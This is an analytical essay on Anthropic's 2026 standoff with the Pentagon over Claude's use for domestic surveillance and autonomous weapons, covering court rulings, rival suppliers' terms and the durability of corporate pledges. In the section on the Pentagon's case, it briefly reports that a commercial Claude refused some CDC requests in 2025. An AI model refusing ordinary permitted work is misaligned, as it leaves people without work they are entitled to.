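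Location records often identify a phone by a number instead of its owner's name, but this gives the owner little protection. Suppose a phone spends every night at one house, most weekdays at a hospital and one Saturday afternoon at a demonstration. The house and the workplace are often enough to identify the owner, and the demonstration suggests something about the owner's politics. If an analyst needed an hour to do this for one person, doing it for 250 million adults would take 125,000 years of full-time work. If a language model could do it for one cent a person, it would cost $2.5 million. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could remove a practical limit on surveillance, the cost of analysts' time, without any change in the law.

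Anthropic's core argument, as Amodei wrote, is that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. According to a New York Times report that Bang and Gallagher cite, Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much of the agency's electronic eavesdropping. But it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to collect and analyse unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk. If the report is right, Anthropic accepted surveillance that a specific statute regulates and refused surveillance that the law barely regulates.

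Part of the disagreement may have been about what "mass surveillance" means. In *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026), a set of short essays from Stanford, Curt Langlotz writes that the public probably understands the term much more broadly than federal regulations define it. A ban might stop the government from tracking citizens itself but let it analyse similar data it had bought. An official could therefore truthfully say that mass surveillance was illegal and still approve what Anthropic meant by the term.

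### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide policy. Amy Zegart, who studies national security at Stanford, defends that position, arguing that the Pentagon does not generally police the country and that its intelligence agencies focus abroad, under laws and oversight. She is troubled that an unelected company with worldwide financial interests would tell the government how to protect its citizens. She compares Anthropic to the maker of one component of the F-35 fighter jet demanding a veto over how pilots use the aircraft in war.

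The limits also raise a practical worry about who decides in an emergency. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on being able to reach a supplier. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit Claude's use in individual cases.

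But someone still has to interpret even a fixed rule. Langlotz asks whether a human is meaningfully in control when a fighter pilot switches on an autopilot that makes split-second targeting decisions. A supplier and an air force could disagree about that in good faith. Zegart adds that a rigid requirement for human control could be dangerous when the military has to intercept an incoming nuclear missile.

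The Pentagon also had reason to want predictable tools. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody accused it of malice, but a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

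### Who decides when the usual checks fail

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it could hire someone else. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected to them mostly because he thought current AI was too unreliable to control them. Suppliers often give customers similar warnings about uses their products can't handle safely.

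The surveillance limit is harder to defend by arguing that Claude would do the work badly, because Claude might do it well. Anthropic was judging what a government ought to do to its citizens. The objection that elected officials should make such decisions is most serious here, because voters can remove a president but not the directors of an AI company. If companies are free to set such limits, another company could withhold its model from a government that planned to tax it or break it up.

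But an "all lawful uses" clause also gives authority to the executive branch's own lawyers, who usually decide first whether a use is lawful and, for intelligence work, often do so in secret. The National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans for years before Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The government had maintained that the programme was legal, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. During those years, a supplier bound by such a clause would have had little basis for refusing to help, and voters could not have objected to a programme they didn't know about.

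Elections are therefore a weaker check on secret surveillance than on most government policy, and a government that used surveillance against its opponents could weaken that check further. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* gives a reason to take this risk seriously in the United States. It cites a February 2026 New York Times report that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed Google, Meta and other companies for information on users who had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The article does not report whether any of those users faced consequences.

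Neither side has a very good claim to settle the question alone. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, argues that democratic institutions should set the terms. She also rejects the idea of Anthropic as a hero, because the Pentagon already used Claude widely and Anthropic had integrated it with products from Palantir, which is deeply involved in surveillance. But Congress had made little progress on the limits its members had proposed. Until Congress acts, one can defend a company's refusal as keeping the question open, because it is easier to permit a national system of profiles later than to dismantle one that agencies already rely on. That defence would be much weaker if Congress debated the practice openly and approved it.

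A government can also go too far in enforcing its authority. Zegart's fellow contributor Michele Elam writes that students who want to start companies now ask her whether the government will take or destroy a product that doesn't fit its preferences. Langlotz thinks private companies should not determine military strategy, but that the government should not threaten a company's existence because it dislikes the company's values. The Pentagon could have respected both principles by ending the contract and buying from another supplier.

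### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, each with its own definition of the term. On March 26 Judge Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the orders from Trump and Hegseth as well as the designation under one of the laws. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. In Washington, three appeals judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of their order. The United States was then at war with Iran, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference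 with how the military obtained vital technology during a conflict.

The final rulings also reached opposite results. The table's second column gives Judge Lin's August 27 decision, and the third gives the appeals court's September 25 decision, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes it.

| Question | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
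| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond before the ban? | Yes | No, responding afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The courts applied laws with different wording, but they also disagreed more fundamentally about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin relied on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years, had given it a high security clearance, and was still close to a deal with it after the designation. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into its models. She concluded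 that officials had made an example of a critic, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The majority in Washington drew nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same history. The Pentagon had not retaliated during the years when Anthropic publicly called for AI safety, and it kept seeking a deal after the company published articles on the subject. The majority therefore thought that Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", rather than its opinions, had caused the ban. The Pentagon's continued negotiations are consistent with both accounts.

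The majority's reading of the law affects every designer who wants to limit how a government customer uses a product. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

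A supplier has almost no way to enforce a limit that exists only in a contract, but training that limit into the model can now give the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude the supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented largely for this reason, warning that the government could designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review goes further and suggests that the ruling could apply to a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

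The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. It does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In early December 2026, the request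 still appeared to be pending.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The majority in Washington doubted that the label had done much damage, and pointed to reports that investors valued the company at more than $900 billion. Both may be true, and a company of that size can afford to lose a customer and pay for two lawsuits. A small supplier that earned most of its income from the Pentagon would have found the same ultimatum much harder to refuse.

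### The terms other companies accepted

When Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline, Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses. Transformer reported that day that, according to Michael, OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle but had not signed. OpenAI was reportedly "not close" to a deal at the time, but it announced one on the night of February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

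OpenAI accepted the principle of all lawful uses but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It would provide the models only through the cloud, where it could run its own safety systems, and not on weapons or other equipment in the field. After criticism, it said it had added wording to cover the purchase of Americans' personal data. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, and OpenAI also had an interest in describing its terms as strict.

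The two companies' written limits look similar but differ in who can enforce them. OpenAI kept control of the servers, so it might be able to detect and block a prohibited use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Much still depends on the contract's exact wording. If it defines prohibited uses by what existing law forbids, the filters will not block practices that the law allows. The Washington court's reasoning may also apply more strongly to OpenAI, because a supplier that can block a request during an operation has more power to interfere than one that has handed over a fixed copy. Nothing suggests, however, that the Pentagon plans to use the ruling against OpenAI.

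Some employees tried to influence their companies' terms. OpenAI's lead robotics researcher resigned over the Pentagon contract, according to Strover, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief in support of Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. They withheld their help or threatened to, as Forethought hopes human staff will do, but this did not stop the deal. Jennifer King, another of the Stanford contributors, thinks public opinion had more effect, and that OpenAI adopted a limit on surveillance because the alternative was so unpopular. If she is right, Anthropic's refusal changed a competitor's terms even though it lost Anthropic the contract.

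The Pentagon was able to switch suppliers within hours, an example of replaceability, but the new product and terms were not quite the same. xAI's agreement shows how little limits on military use can achieve if even one capable supplier does not impose them.

### How long company limits last

Anthropic shortened its list of restrictions as its military business grew. It already applied a looser policy to the Pentagon than to other customers, and it gave up most of the remaining restrictions during the negotiations. It kept the last two despite a direct threat from the government, which is impressive, but a single refusal by its leaders does not show what their successors would do.

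Earlier pledges to limit military use of AI did not last long. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, less than seven years later, it removed those commitments and argued that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

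These examples show that a company can drop a pledge without anyone else's consent, but not how often companies do so, because broken pledges get more news coverage than kept ones. A contract is somewhat better, since neither party can change it alone before it expires. But the Pentagon could wait for a new contract with Anthropic, demand different terms and take its business elsewhere when Anthropic refused.

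A law on purchased data would cover Palantir and xAI as well as Anthropic, and it would still apply when the Pentagon changed suppliers, though a later Congress could repeal it and an agency might break it in secret. King notes that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bipartisan bill in 2026 to limit the government's purchase of brokered data for domestic intelligence. Wyden also wrote to Amodei and three of his rivals to ask whether they prohibited government customers from using their products to analyse such data.
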